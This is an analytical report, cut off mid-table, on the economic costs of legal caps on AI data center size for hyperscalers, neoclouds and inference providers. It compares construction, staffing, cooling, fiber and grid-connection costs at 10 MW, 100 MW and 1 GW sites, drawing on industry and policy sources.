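# Economic costs of AI facility size caps for cloud and inference providers

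## What a facility cap is and what an AI site costs

Artificial intelligence runs in data centers, which are buildings that house specialized chips and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Companies use the chips for training and inference. Training makes or changes a model, and for the largest models a single job can occupy many thousands of chips for months. Inference runs a finished model to do things like answer a question or write code, and it involves a huge number of small jobs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that a free chatbot uses around 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word prompt. At that rate, one megawatt (MW) could handle well over a million prompts an hour.

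A facility cap is a legal limit on the computing power or electrical capacity of one AI site. It is one of several proposals from researchers and campaigners who fear that AI far more capable than people could escape human control. They see hardware as the easiest thing to regulate because the chips are expensive, few firms make them, and large collections of them are hard to hide. A cap would also affect companies that never train a large model but want big sites to rent out chips or run finished models for paying customers. One possible remedy is an inference exemption, which would remove or raise the cap for sites that only run finished models.

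Hyperscalers are companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that run cloud data centers at very large scale. Neoclouds are newer firms, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out AI chips. An inference provider runs trained models for customers on its own or rented chips, so a cap could affect it through the rent it pays even if it owns no building. Cloud companies group nearby data centers into regions and divide each region into availability zones, which they build to fail independently of one another. A campus is several data center buildings on one piece of land with a shared power supply.

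### What a cap limits and what it leaves free

An effective cap has to count a whole campus as one site, because a developer could comply with a cap on single buildings by putting up ten of them side by side. Legislators would also have to decide whether two campuses joined by a fast cable count as one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on jobs together. A facility cap with that definition would be much stricter than one that counted each campus separately, since cloud companies deliberately link their sites within a region.

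A facility cap puts no ceiling on the number of sites. A company that wants a gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) under a 100 MW cap can build ten sites and end up, on paper, with the same capacity. A limit on total compute is different, because it rations the chips that a company or country may own wherever it keeps them. Different again is a limit on training runs, which counts all the arithmetic that goes into one model, in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can exceed that limit even on a small site by waiting long enough. A site that performs 10^19 operations per second needs 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach 10^27 operations. A site ten times as fast gets there in under four months. (Real training uses only part of a chip's rated speed, so actual times would be longer.)

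A cap on the site therefore slows training, provided the developer cannot join several sites together. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* suggests that developers could join sites without greatly increasing training time or construction costs, though the engineering would be harder. That weakens the cap as a safety measure. It also means that the expense of a cap comes from spreading capacity across more sites, since nobody has to give any up.

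Spreading capacity across more sites costs money. A small site may cost more per megawatt to build and run than a large one, and delays add to the expense. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), models a hypothetical 100 MW site in the United States and estimates that opening a year late would lose $543 million, about 5.5 percent of the site's roughly $10 billion life-cycle value. In the same model, a doubling of electricity prices costs $441 million. A cap need not cause a year's delay, because ten small projects can go ahead at once. The chips, which are the most expensive equipment, usually arrive only at the end of construction, so they need not sit idle. But each extra site needs its own permit and grid connection, and either can go wrong.

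Suitable land with power is also scarce. Epoch AI expected five campuses of a gigawatt or more to come online in 2026 (Quartz, 2026). Replacing those five would take at least 500 sites of 10 MW each. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, a range Pilz and Heim thought was probably too low. Under a 10 MW cap, companies would bid against each other for hundreds of plots at once.

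### The numbers in actual proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, surveyed eight proposals for international AI agreements. Their catalog of policies includes on-site inspectors and kill switches but no limit on the size of a site. The closest entries are two limits on processing speed. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the limit of 10^19 operations per second to Andrea Miotti and co-authors, and the limit of 10^20 to Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute.

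Such figures can be converted to megawatts using a standard chip. The Nvidia H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as that speed, or about 10^15 operations per second. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with about 10 MW, or about 1 kilowatt per chip. On that basis, 10^19 operations per second takes about 10 MW and 10^20 about 100 MW.

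Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes a hard limit on "the compute rate of AI model outputs", which applies to an AI system rather than a building. The proposal is in the chapter *How to not build AGI*, and the *Appendixes* define the rate as the computation that goes into a system's next output divided by the time between outputs. This includes all computation that could have changed the output, but not other users' unrelated queries on nearby hardware. A gigawatt campus serving millions of separate users could therefore comply, while one enormous system spread over several small sites could exceed the limit. The limit is closer to a facility cap when a provider gives a whole cluster to one model, because Aguirre equates the compute rate of a network working at a steady rate with the speed of the cluster that runs it.

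The essay also describes a way to cap the size of a group of chips, using hardware in each chip that accepts connections only from a list of approved partners. It also proposes requiring remote permission for linked clusters above 10^18 operations per second. Both measures apply to the links between chips, regardless of the size of the building.

It is less clear what the 10^19 limit applies to. *A Narrow Path*, the plan by Miotti and co-authors, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The survey lists 10^19 as a flat prohibition, above a 10^17 tier that requires a license. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief from the campaign group ControlAI, uses the same 10^17 threshold and applies it to cloud providers and data centers, which would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. If the 10^19 limit also applies to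 them, it is the closest of these proposals to a facility cap, and it would take effect at about 10 MW.

By contrast, the draft by Scher and colleagues would concentrate chips in monitored sites. Only groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025 and less than a single rack of Nvidia's recent servers, could stay outside them. Larger groups must go into declared facilities, and countries may not spread chips across more sites than inspectors can cover. Countries must also consolidate chips into even fewer sites on request. The draft sets no maximum site size, and large data centers can stay where they are under private ownership.

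Their reason is that concentrated chips are easier to monitor and, in an emergency, to switch off. A 10 MW facility cap would work against this by creating more and smaller sites to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten interpret a single open-source analysis as showing that satellites stop reliably identifying data centers at about that size.

| Proposal | Threshold | What it applies to | H100-equivalents | Power at 1 kW per H100 |
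|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents | Chips outside monitored sites | 16 | 0.016 MW |
| ControlAI | 10^17 operations per second | License for cloud providers and data centers | 100 | 0.1 MW |
| *A Narrow Path*, per Koopmanschap and Barten | 10^19 operations per second | Prohibition; unit unclear | 10,000 | 10 MW |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^20 operations per second | Running speed of an AI system | 100,000 | 100 MW |

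The last column will date quickly because newer chips do more computation per watt. By December 2025, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 MW, or about 2 kilowatts each, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. In 16-bit arithmetic, a chip of that generation is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100, so 10^20 operations per second now needs about 40,000 chips and 80 MW. A footnote in Keep the Future Human equates 1,000 H100s with 100 B200s, which are of the same generation as the GB200. That tenfold ratio makes sense only if the B200's speed is measured at a lower numerical precision, where it runs faster. On that basis, 10^20 operations per second needs about 20 MW. A cap set in operations per second would have to specify the precision, because otherwise the same limit could be read as either 80 MW or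 20 MW.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Together, these rates imply that computing per watt at the largest sites doubles about every two years. A cap in operations per second would therefore force sites to use fewer megawatts as chips improve, while a cap in megawatts would let the computing power at each site keep growing.

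### Three reference caps

The effects of a cap depend heavily on its level. Caps of 10 MW, 100 MW and 1 GW of IT capacity per site cover most of the range. IT capacity is the electrical power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.14, which Epoch AI takes as typical for AI sites, a 100 MW site draws about 114 MW from the grid at full load.

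A 10 MW site holds about 10,000 H100s, which matches the 10^19 figure. A company that wanted a gigawatt would need a hundred such sites.

A cap of 100 MW would have affected almost no one in September 2024, when the largest known AI site, Colossus 1 in Memphis, reached 100,000 H100-equivalents. By June 2025, the largest known site had reached 300,000, according to Epoch AI's data. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call 100 MW "large, but no longer frontier-training scale". A cap at that level would now rule out the main sites of every leading developer but leave much of the ordinary cloud business unaffected.

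A 1 GW cap would affect only the largest campuses, which began to appear in 2026, and the bigger ones companies plan to build after them.

### What a megawatt of AI capacity costs

Epoch AI's 2026 model puts the cost of a 1 GW site at $8.5 million per megawatt per year, assuming an American hyperscaler owns the site, fills it with GB200 servers and runs it on grid power. The model builds on an earlier one from GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, which put the cost of a 100 MW site at $10.8 million per megawatt per year. The two totals are a poor guide to how cost varies with size, because Epoch AI also switched to a newer generation of servers and updated selected prices.

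Electricity for one megawatt of equipment costs about $590,000 a year, or 7 percent of the total. This estimate uses Epoch AI's inputs of 71 percent average use, a PUE of 1.14, and a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Most of the rest is capital. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 million per megawatt of server power, with $30 million for IT hardware and $14 million for everything else. To compare those sums with yearly bills, economists multiply them by a capital recovery factor, the share of the purchase price the owner must earn back each year to recover it with a return over the equipment's life. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networks, which wear out or go out of date within a few years, and 0.13 for buildings and plant.

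| Part of the cost | Capital per MW | Cost per MW per year | Can site size change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and network | $30 million | $7.2 million | Hardly |
| Building, cooling, electrical plant, land | $14 million | $1.8 million | Yes |
| Electricity | none | $0.6 million | Yes, through price and PUE |
| Staff | none | Very small | Yes |

The yearly figures add up to $9.6 million, more than Epoch AI's total, because the capital costs come from an earlier estimate with a slightly different base. The proportions are more useful than the sum, but they depend heavily on how long the chips last. Epoch AI finds that a three-year life for the IT equipment would raise the annual cost to about $13 million per megawatt, and a seven-year life would lower it to about $7 million. That difference is ten times the electricity bill.

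A facility cap can barely affect the cost of chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that IT equipment costs about the same worldwide and makes up the large majority of capital spending. Any volume discount presumably depends on how many chips a company orders, and a hyperscaler can place the same order whether the chips go to one campus or ten. Site size can affect the cost of buildings, substations, cooling, power, guards and technicians. A cap may also add the cost of fiber between sites. In the table, building, plant and electricity make up about a quarter of the yearly cost, so if a cap made all three a fifth more expensive, the yearly cost per megawatt would rise by about 5 percent.

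The broker Bernstein's estimates give the site a larger share of the cost. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (Investing.com, 2025) reports that Bernstein put a gigawatt at $35 billion, compared with Nvidia's $50 billion to $60 billion. Of the $5.9 million cost of each server rack, Bernstein assigned $3.4 million to computing hardware and $2.5 million to physical infrastructure. It put electricity at about $1.3 billion a year and treated staff costs as negligible. With Epoch AI's recovery factors, these numbers raise the part that site size can affect to about 40 percent of the yearly cost, so the same one-fifth increase in that part would add 8 percent to the total. A cap would have to make small sites much more expensive to build or run, or delay them for a long time, to raise the cost of a megawatt by a quarter.

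### What the evidence can show

No published study appears to estimate the cost of a facility cap, so any estimate has to rely on evidence gathered for other purposes. Cost models are good at showing which inputs matter. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that the trends in their model are more useful than any specific figure, and the model takes site size as given. Operator surveys and construction records compare real sites of different sizes, but large sites also tend to be newer and in cheaper places, which makes the effect of size harder to isolate. Grid records can show how long a connection takes.

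Benchmarks of models in service and measurements of network delay help show how small or remote a site can be before inference gets slower or more expensive. Technical studies of inference-only sites help assess whether a regulator could trust an exemption for them. The sites companies choose today suggest that they prefer large ones, but many campuses mix training with inference, and these choices don't show how much companies would pay to keep building at that size. Local restrictions on data centers come closest to an experiment, because companies had to spend money responding to them. Company accounts show how thin the margins are. A 5 percent rise in costs that a hyperscaler would barely notice could matter a good deal to a neocloud with heavy debts.

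## Construction and cooling costs at different site sizes

A facility cap barely changes what chips cost, so its direct cost must come from construction, staff and electricity. Most evidence on how these costs vary with size comes from the ordinary data center industry, where 20 MW counts as a large site.

### The Uptime Institute's cost model

In January 2026 the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and surveys their operators, published a simple cost model for companies deciding whether to build a data center or rent space in one (colocation). In *How scale and occupancy shape data center and colo economics*, Rogers (2026) infers costs from the accounts of two large colocation companies, Equinix and Digital Realty. Their net profit has typically been about 10 percent of revenue, so about 90 cents of every dollar of rent pays for land, construction, finance, power and staff.

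A company that built an identical site for itself would pay the same 90 cents, but only the space it fills does useful work. With half the site empty, each megawatt in use costs $1.80 for every dollar of rent. A small site also costs more to build, so Rogers multiplies by a scale factor, S:

relative cost = S × 0.9 / O

O is occupancy, the share of the site's designed power capacity that its equipment uses. A relative cost of 1 means building costs the same as renting. The scale factors come from average American construction costs in a 2025 guide by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, with the largest sites set to 1.

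| Site size | Construction cost per MW | Scale factor | Relative cost at 90% occupancy | Relative cost at 60% occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 MW | $13.0 million | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.89 |
| 5–20 MW | $11.7 million | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.71 |
| Above 20 MW | $10.3 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

Occupancy affects these costs more than size does. Rogers gives the example of a 4 MW site in Cardiff that starts out 40 percent full and reaches 80 percent in its fifth year. By the formula, its relative cost falls from 2.8 to 1.4 while its size stays the same. A cap could also affect occupancy, because Rogers lists demand scattered over several sites as one reason companies leave space unused. If a cloud company would fill 95 percent of one campus but only 85 percent of a hundred small sites, the lower occupancy alone would raise its building cost per megawatt in use by 12 percent, nearly as much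 as the penalty for building small. A provider that can send any request to any of its sites should avoid most of this increase. One that leases whole blocks of chips to single customers could have chips left over at many sites, in groups too small to lease.

At the prices in the table, a gigawatt of capacity costs $10.3 billion to build at sites above 20 MW and $11.7 billion to build as a hundred 10 MW sites, which is $1.4 billion or 14 percent more. That extra cost is about 3 percent of the $44 billion that a complete gigawatt costs with chips included. Using Epoch AI's recovery factor of 0.13 for buildings, the extra cost is $182 million a year, or 2 percent of the $8.5 billion a year that a gigawatt costs to own and run. If the 14 percent applies to the more recent construction cost of $14 million per megawatt, the extra cost is about $250 million a year, or 3 percent.

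Rogers gives $11.7 million per megawatt for the middle band, sites of 5 to 20 MW. Epoch AI quotes the same 2025 guide as giving that exact figure as the average across 19 markets, which range from $9.3 million in San Antonio to $15 million in Reno. The match may be a coincidence. Either way, large campuses tend to be built where land and labor are cheap, so some of the 14 percent may reflect Texas prices more than size.

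Location affects construction costs more than site size does. The 2026 edition of Cushman & Wakefield's *Data Center Development Cost Guide*, as reported in CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*, puts costs in the United States and Canada at $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt before chips. Texas markets are among the cheapest, and Silicon Valley, Chicago and New York are among the most expensive. The $14.4 million gap is ten times the extra cost per megawatt of building at 10 MW. A cap would therefore raise costs by much more than the difference between size bands if it pushed developers out of cheap markets. It might raise them by less if small sites let developers build in cheap towns that could never supply a gigawatt.

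The timing of construction affects its cost about as much as the size of the site does. International Business Times' *US Data Center Construction Costs Surge 13%* (2026) reports that the consultancy Turner & Townsend, which studied more than 500 projects in 62 markets, measured a 13 percent rise in American construction costs in a single year. If prices keep rising at that rate, building small this year will cost roughly as much as building large next year.

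### Why small sites cost more to build

Rogers gives two main reasons. Large sites spread fixed expenses over more megawatts, and large orders earn discounts.

The substation, where transformers step down high-voltage power for distribution around the site, is a good example of a fixed expense. Operators want a spare transformer in case one fails, and the spare adds proportionally more to the cost of a small site. *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026), from Argonne National Laboratory, sets out planning rules for this equipment. It measures load in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a figure slightly higher than the same load in megawatts. A site of 15 to 30 MVA gets two transformers, each able to carry the whole load, so it buys twice the capacity it needs. A site of 30 to 80 MVA gets three, each able to carry half the load, and buys 1.5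 times what it needs. Above 80 MVA, a site gets four, each able to carry a third of the load, and buys about 1.33 times what it needs.

A 10 MW site is close to the 15 MVA threshold above which these rules call for high-voltage substations. With a PUE of 1.2, the site needs about 16 MVA and therefore two substations with a transformer each. With a PUE of 1.1, it needs 14 MVA and no high-voltage substations, presumably because the utility can supply it at medium voltage. A developer facing a 10 MW cap would have good reason to stay at or below 15 MVA.

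Equipment nearer the chips offers no such savings. Challa and colleagues divide a site into power pods, blocks of electrical equipment that each serve 2.5 MW of computing in their worked examples. Each pod has its own transformer, backup generator, switchboard, four battery-backed power supplies and twelve distribution units. The number of pods rises in proportion to capacity, from four at a 10 MW site to forty at a 100 MW site.

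The substation can explain only part of the 14 percent gap. Power infrastructure makes up 21 percent of the cost of a new site in the 2026 guide, so it would have to cost two-thirds more at a small site to produce the whole gap. Among the other costs, shell construction and sitework make up 17 percent, contingencies 16 percent and land 7 percent, and a developer with a hundred plots has to survey, clear and fence every one.

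Under a cap, a hyperscaler should keep its bulk discounts on building equipment, as it would on chips, and it could have much of that equipment assembled in a factory for a hundred identical sites. Rogers designed the model for companies that build one modest data center for their own use and have little bargaining power, so 14 percent looks high for a hyperscaler. The figure fits a smaller provider that builds one or two sites at a time better. However, Rogers thinks construction prices understate the advantage of size because they leave out savings in procurement and operations.

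### Whether the savings continue above 100 MW

The top band in Rogers's table starts at 20 MW and has no upper limit. The table therefore gives a 100 MW site and a 1 GW campus the same cost per megawatt, which makes a 100 MW cap appear to add no cost. This results from how Rogers drew the bands and is not evidence about the costs of real campuses.

One way to estimate costs at larger sites is to extend the trend from smaller ones. James Hamilton, a longtime Amazon engineer, has argued that savings from size are logarithmic, meaning that each tenfold increase in size saves about the same amount. If typical sites in the two lower bands are 2 MW and 10 MW, the cost per megawatt falls by about $1.9 million with each tenfold increase. At that rate, a 100 MW site would cost $9.8 million per megawatt and a gigawatt campus about $8 million, so a 100 MW cap would raise construction costs by nearly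 a quarter compared with a gigawatt campus.

Those prices come from the 2025 guide and mostly cover conventional sites. Costs have since risen by 21 percent. AI sites also need liquid cooling, and Turner & Townsend's *AI data centre rush raises alarm over construction supply chain* puts the extra cost at 7 to 10 percent, based on a comparison of American projects with similar IT capacity. With both adjustments, the curve predicts that a gigawatt campus would cost between $10 million and $11 million per megawatt today.

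Real campuses cost more than that. MSCI, a financial data company, calculates that the largest data center deal of 2025, for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, implied a price of just over $15 million per megawatt. The most common price range that year was $10 million to $15 million. The property firm CBRE, in its *Midyear Outlook* (2026), gives $14 million to $16 million for the most demanding builds, and Epoch AI's typical figure for frontier sites is $14 million. These figures are not strictly comparable, because a deal price can include land and the developer's profit. But if gigawatt campuses were dramatically cheaper per megawatt, the prices companies pay for them should show some sign of it.

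Challa and colleagues worked out the equipment needed for a 100 MW site and a 500 MW site, and most of it grows in exact proportion to the site's power capacity.

| Equipment | 100 MW site | 500 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| Backup generators | 40 | 200 |
| Battery-backed power supplies | 160 | 800 |
| 50 MVA transformers | 4 | 20 |
| 250 MVA transformers | 0 | 4 |
| Voltage-support units | 0 | 1 |

The larger site needs another layer of transformers because it takes power at a higher voltage, and its swings in demand are big enough to require a machine that steadies the voltage. It has twice the transformer capacity per megawatt of the smaller design. Some of this increase is only a change in who pays, since the utility would have to step the power down elsewhere to supply five separate 100 MW sites. Challa and colleagues also assume that every site is built from identical blocks, as is standard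 in the industry, so their equipment counts don't show what a better layout would save.

Most developers put several copies of one building on a campus and give each its own backup systems, a practice that McKinsey's *Scaling bigger, faster, cheaper data centers with smarter designs* criticizes. Diesel generators usually supply 3.5 to 4 MW each, so a data center of 30 to 60 MW needs eight to 15 before spares. A gigawatt campus designed the same way needs up to 290, which is just as many per megawatt. McKinsey recommends planning backup for the campus as a whole so that buildings can share spare equipment.

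McKinsey estimates that better design and construction could cut capital spending by 10 to 20 percent per data center. Developers mostly do not make these savings yet. Much of the reduction would come from standard designs, better scheduling and involving contractors earlier, which would also help small sites. A cap would rule out only the savings that depend on sharing equipment across a campus. Even if it ruled out the full 20 percent, the loss would be $2.8 million per megawatt, or about $360,000 a year, roughly 4 percent of the total yearly cost.

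Turner & Townsend partly disagrees, finding that "mega campuses" for AI training, with several connected buildings, bring economies of scale that single data centers and gradual expansions are less likely to achieve. The firm has the project records to judge this, though the saving may be small. The minimum efficient scale for construction, the size beyond which building bigger no longer appreciably lowers unit cost, is probably between 20 MW and 100 MW.

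### Staff

Data centers need staff on site day and night. KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) puts the yearly labor cost of a 30 MW site in the United States at about $4.0 million, or $133,000 per megawatt. One industry expert KPMG interviewed said that keeping one person on shift all year takes four employees. Another said that a site can grow from 30 MW to 80 MW "within the same cost frame" because the staff do the same amount of work.

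If the same crew could run any site from 10 MW to 80 MW, labor would cost $400,000 per megawatt a year at 10 MW and $50,000 at 80 MW. The $350,000 difference is about 4 percent of the yearly cost of a megawatt of AI capacity, and it exceeds the extra construction cost of a small site. Brokers and modelers treat staff costs as negligible, which is right for a gigawatt campus, but at 10 MW staff could be the largest added cost of a size cap.

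The true gap is probably smaller. KPMG's $4.0 million includes network monitoring, customer service and overheads, which a company with a hundred sites can run from one office. Engineers alone cost between $1.17 million and $1.4 million. If only engineers need to be on site, the difference falls to between $100,000 and $125,000 per megawatt. KPMG also concludes that staffing per megawatt "reduces only modestly with scale", which is hard to reconcile with the remark about 80 MW. The benchmark covers conventional cloud sites, and AI sites tend to need more specialist maintenance.

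KPMG finds that the cost of guards per megawatt doesn't fall much as a standalone site grows, because a bigger site has a longer perimeter and more entrances. The cost does fall on a campus, where several buildings share a gatehouse, patrols and a control room. A hundred separate sites wouldn't get this saving.

Sites above 100 MW have little left to save. KPMG expects shared teams to make campuses of that size somewhat more efficient, but a $4.0 million crew at 100 MW already costs only $40,000 per megawatt, about half a percent of the yearly total.

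Operators may find it harder to hire staff than to pay them. A hundred sites, each with one engineer and one guard on duty at all times, would need 800 employees. In the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), 53 percent of 607 operators had trouble filling open jobs, up from 46 percent a year earlier. Large AI projects already contribute to the shortage, and a 10 MW cap would make it worse.

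### Cooling

Cooling and power losses consume more electricity per unit of computing in small data centers than in large ones. Donnellan and colleagues surveyed operators in spring 2026 and found an average power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.52 across 644 responses. The average for respondents' largest sites was 1.45. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) weights the overall average by facility capacity and gets 1.36. The gap between the unweighted and weighted averages has widened since 2023, when they were 1.58 and 1.47.

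Uptime Institute's earlier analysis, *Large data centers are mostly more efficient, analysis confirms* (Davis, 2024), sorted the 2023 survey responses by IT capacity and also found that PUE improved clearly as sites got larger. The institute's *Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size* (2025) drew on 681 responses and found that PUE varied substantially between regions and sites, although the global average, 1.54 in 2025, had hardly changed since 2018.

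Large sites are more efficient, but a cap affects efficiency only if size is the reason. Donnellan and colleagues say the largest sites in their sample are more efficient partly because they are newer. More than a quarter of respondents work in buildings over 15 years old, while newer buildings routinely reach 1.3 or better where the design and climate allow it. A cap on new construction would replace a new campus with new small sites, and none of these averages compares the two. Davis does identify one effect of size itself, which would matter later in a site's life: owners of small sites have less reason to modernize them because the energy savings are too small to repay the expense.

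Design is another explanation, and some evidence separates its effect from that of size. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* (Koomey et al., 2026) compares company averages for the world's top twenty data center operators, 13 of which publish both PUE and water use. All of them are very large, yet their results differ. Companies that control the servers, the building and the cooling tend to have a lower PUE because they can design everything to work together. A landlord with many tenants has to provide cooling that suits all of their equipment. Amazon's cloud division paid for the research and did well in the comparison, though Koomey and colleagues say they kept full editorial independence. If they are right about design, a hyperscaler could keep most of its efficiency at a 10 MW site, while a colocation company might find that harder.

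Liquid cooling should narrow the difference further. In a conventional data center, fans blow cold air past the servers. In most new AI sites, liquid flows through a metal plate on top of each chip and carries the heat away. The liquid can be fairly warm and still do this, so the site needs less refrigeration. The plates are part of the rack, which is the same at any site. By Epoch AI's power figures, 10 MW is enough for about 70 racks of Nvidia's GB200 servers, each with the same cold plates as a rack in Abilene. Pumps and heat exchangers still gain something from size, but the old penalty for poorly managed air largely goes away.

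That efficiency raises upfront costs. In Turner & Townsend's breakdown of American construction costs, mechanical equipment, which is mostly cooling, accounts for 33 percent of the cost of a liquid-cooled site, against 22 percent for an air-cooled one. The building's share is lower at the liquid-cooled site, at 9 percent instead of 14 percent, because denser racks need less floor space. If small cooling plants cost more per megawatt than big ones, the extra cost of building small sites may therefore be higher for AI than Rogers's bands suggest.

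Under Epoch AI's assumptions about price and use, electricity for a megawatt of equipment costs $519,000 a year before overhead, and each 0.1 increase in PUE adds $52,000 a year.

| Comparison | PUE gap | Extra cost per MW per year | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average facility against average weighted by capacity, 2026 | 0.16 | $83,000 | 1.0% |
| Average facility against respondents' largest sites, 2026 | 0.07 | $36,000 | 0.4% |
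| New site at 1.20 against Epoch AI's AI site at 1.14 | 0.06 | $31,000 | 0.4% |

The last row is the most relevant to a cap. German law requires a PUE of 1.2 for data centers that open from July 2026, and Davis expected this to be challenging even for new sites if they also need a lot of backup equipment. A badly designed small site could do much worse. At the industry average of 1.52, its operator would pay almost $200,000 more per megawatt each year than at 1.14, but operators don't have to build sites that inefficient.

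### Links between sites

Splitting a campus into smaller sites also adds the cost of connecting them. Epoch AI estimated this cost for an extreme case, a 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites are next to gas power plants with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fiber connects them in a ring. Burying the cable costs about $53,000 per kilometer and the fiber another $6,700, for a total of $290 million. Each site also needs about 240 optical switches at $20,000 each, which adds $120 million across the network. The combined $410 million is less than 1 percent of the $90 billion cost of building the data centers.

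The network has to be this big because of training. Epoch AI imagines a model with 72 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. About every five seconds, all 23 sites must combine their latest corrections to those numbers, and Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for the exchange. Neighboring sites therefore need a connection of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic.

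A trench costs the same regardless of how much computing it connects, so the cost per megawatt would be higher under a 10 MW cap than at Epoch AI's sites, which average more than 400 MW. A 10 MW site 10 km from its neighbor would spend $530,000 on the trench, or $53,000 per megawatt. At 50 km, it would spend $265,000 per megawatt, about 2 percent of construction costs. Spread over the life of the cable, these costs come to between $7,000 and $34,000 per megawatt a year. Most providers would lease existing fiber instead and avoid the permits that new cable across state lines requires.

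Inference needs very little of this network capacity. Each request goes to one group of chips that holds a copy of the model, and only the question and the answer have to travel. At 0.6 watt-hours for a short prompt, a fully loaded 10 MW site would answer about 4,600 prompts a second. If each exchange takes 10 kilobytes, enough for several pages of text, the traffic comes to about 0.4 gigabits per second, which an ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second would carry easily. Images and video need more, but far less than training. A new model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take under 15 minutes to arrive over the same connection.

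The amounts below are the approximate extra costs per megawatt per year compared with a large campus. They include private fiber but exclude power supply and delays.

| Cost | 10 MW cap | 100 MW cap |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | $180,000 to $250,000 | No measured difference |
| Staff | $100,000 to $350,000 | Under $50,000 |
| Cooling electricity | Up to $83,000 | Probably none |
| Private fiber | $7,000 to $34,000 | Under $4,000 |
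| Total | $290,000 to $720,000 | Under $60,000 |
| Share of $8.5 million yearly cost | 3% to 8% | Under 1% |

There is no column for a 1 GW cap because few campuses have reached that size, so there are hardly any prices to compare. Under a 10 MW cap, a hyperscaler that copied one design a hundred times and monitored every site from one control room should be near the bottom of the range. A neocloud that built each site as a separate project, with its own contractors and a full crew, could be near the top.

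## Power supply for small and large sites

The extra cost of 3 to 8 percent under a 10 MW cap does not account for the wait for electricity. Developers can build a data center in two to three years, according to *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (Thomas and Matevosyan, 2026), a study for the Energy Systems Integration Group, a nonprofit association of power engineers. Power lines and power plants take much longer. Small sites often get electricity sooner than large ones, so a cap could save time while raising costs. Whether it does depends on what is in short supply locally and how many other small sites apply at the same time.

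### From application to power

Electricity travels long distances at high voltage on the transmission grid, then reaches most customers at lower voltage through local distribution networks. A site's size largely determines which network it joins. Thomas and Matevosyan give typical ranges of under 10 MW for distribution, 10 to 30 MW for sub-transmission (the lines in between), and 20 MW or more for transmission. With a PUE of 1.14, a site with 10 MW of IT capacity draws 11.4 MW and can usually join a local circuit. A site with 100 MW of IT capacity draws 114 MW and needs the transmission grid.

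A full connection process has seven steps. First, the developer discusses the project with the utility. Second, the developer files an application with a deposit, technical drawings and a schedule for how demand will grow. Third, the utility chooses a voltage and checks whether nearby lines have room. Size matters most at this third step, because a small site may fit on existing equipment, while a gigawatt campus usually needs new lines.

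In the fourth step, engineers simulate the site's effect on the grid. For a small site, they look mainly at the local circuit and the neighbors' voltage. For a large one, they model the whole region, including what would happen if the data center suddenly stopped drawing power. Utilities designed most of their procedures for loads under 50 to 100 MW and rarely needed such detail before. Demand at AI sites also swings rapidly. One large electronic load in Texas oscillated 23 times a second by up to 50 MW, five times the total demand of a 10 MW site.

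The fifth step is a detailed design for the substation and any upgrades. The sixth is a contract that sets out who pays and how quickly the site may increase its demand. Construction and testing come last, and this step can be the longest if the site needs new transmission lines.

Small sites can still cause problems for the wider grid. In July 2024, an ordinary fault in northern Virginia led 60 data centers to switch to backup power at almost the same time, and the grid lost more than 1,500 MW of demand. Those sites averaged 25 MW. A hundred 10 MW sites with identical backup systems could react to a fault much as a gigawatt campus would, which gives grid operators a reason to study them together.

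A large campus can also get some of its power early through a "bridging interconnection", in which it starts on a local circuit and moves to the transmission grid when its permanent connection is ready. Its first few megawatts may therefore arrive as quickly as a small site's, but the rest must wait for the permanent connection.

### Records of waiting times

Epoch AI writes that grid connection requests above 200 MW take over 55 months to process, and gives this as a reason to build several smaller data centers. The number most likely comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's annual study of power plants. The latest edition, *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), reports a median of 56 months for plants above 200 MW, measured from the first request to commercial operation and including construction. The studies and negotiations took about 30 months.

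| Power plant size | Request to signed agreement (median) | Request to operation (median) |
|---|---|---|
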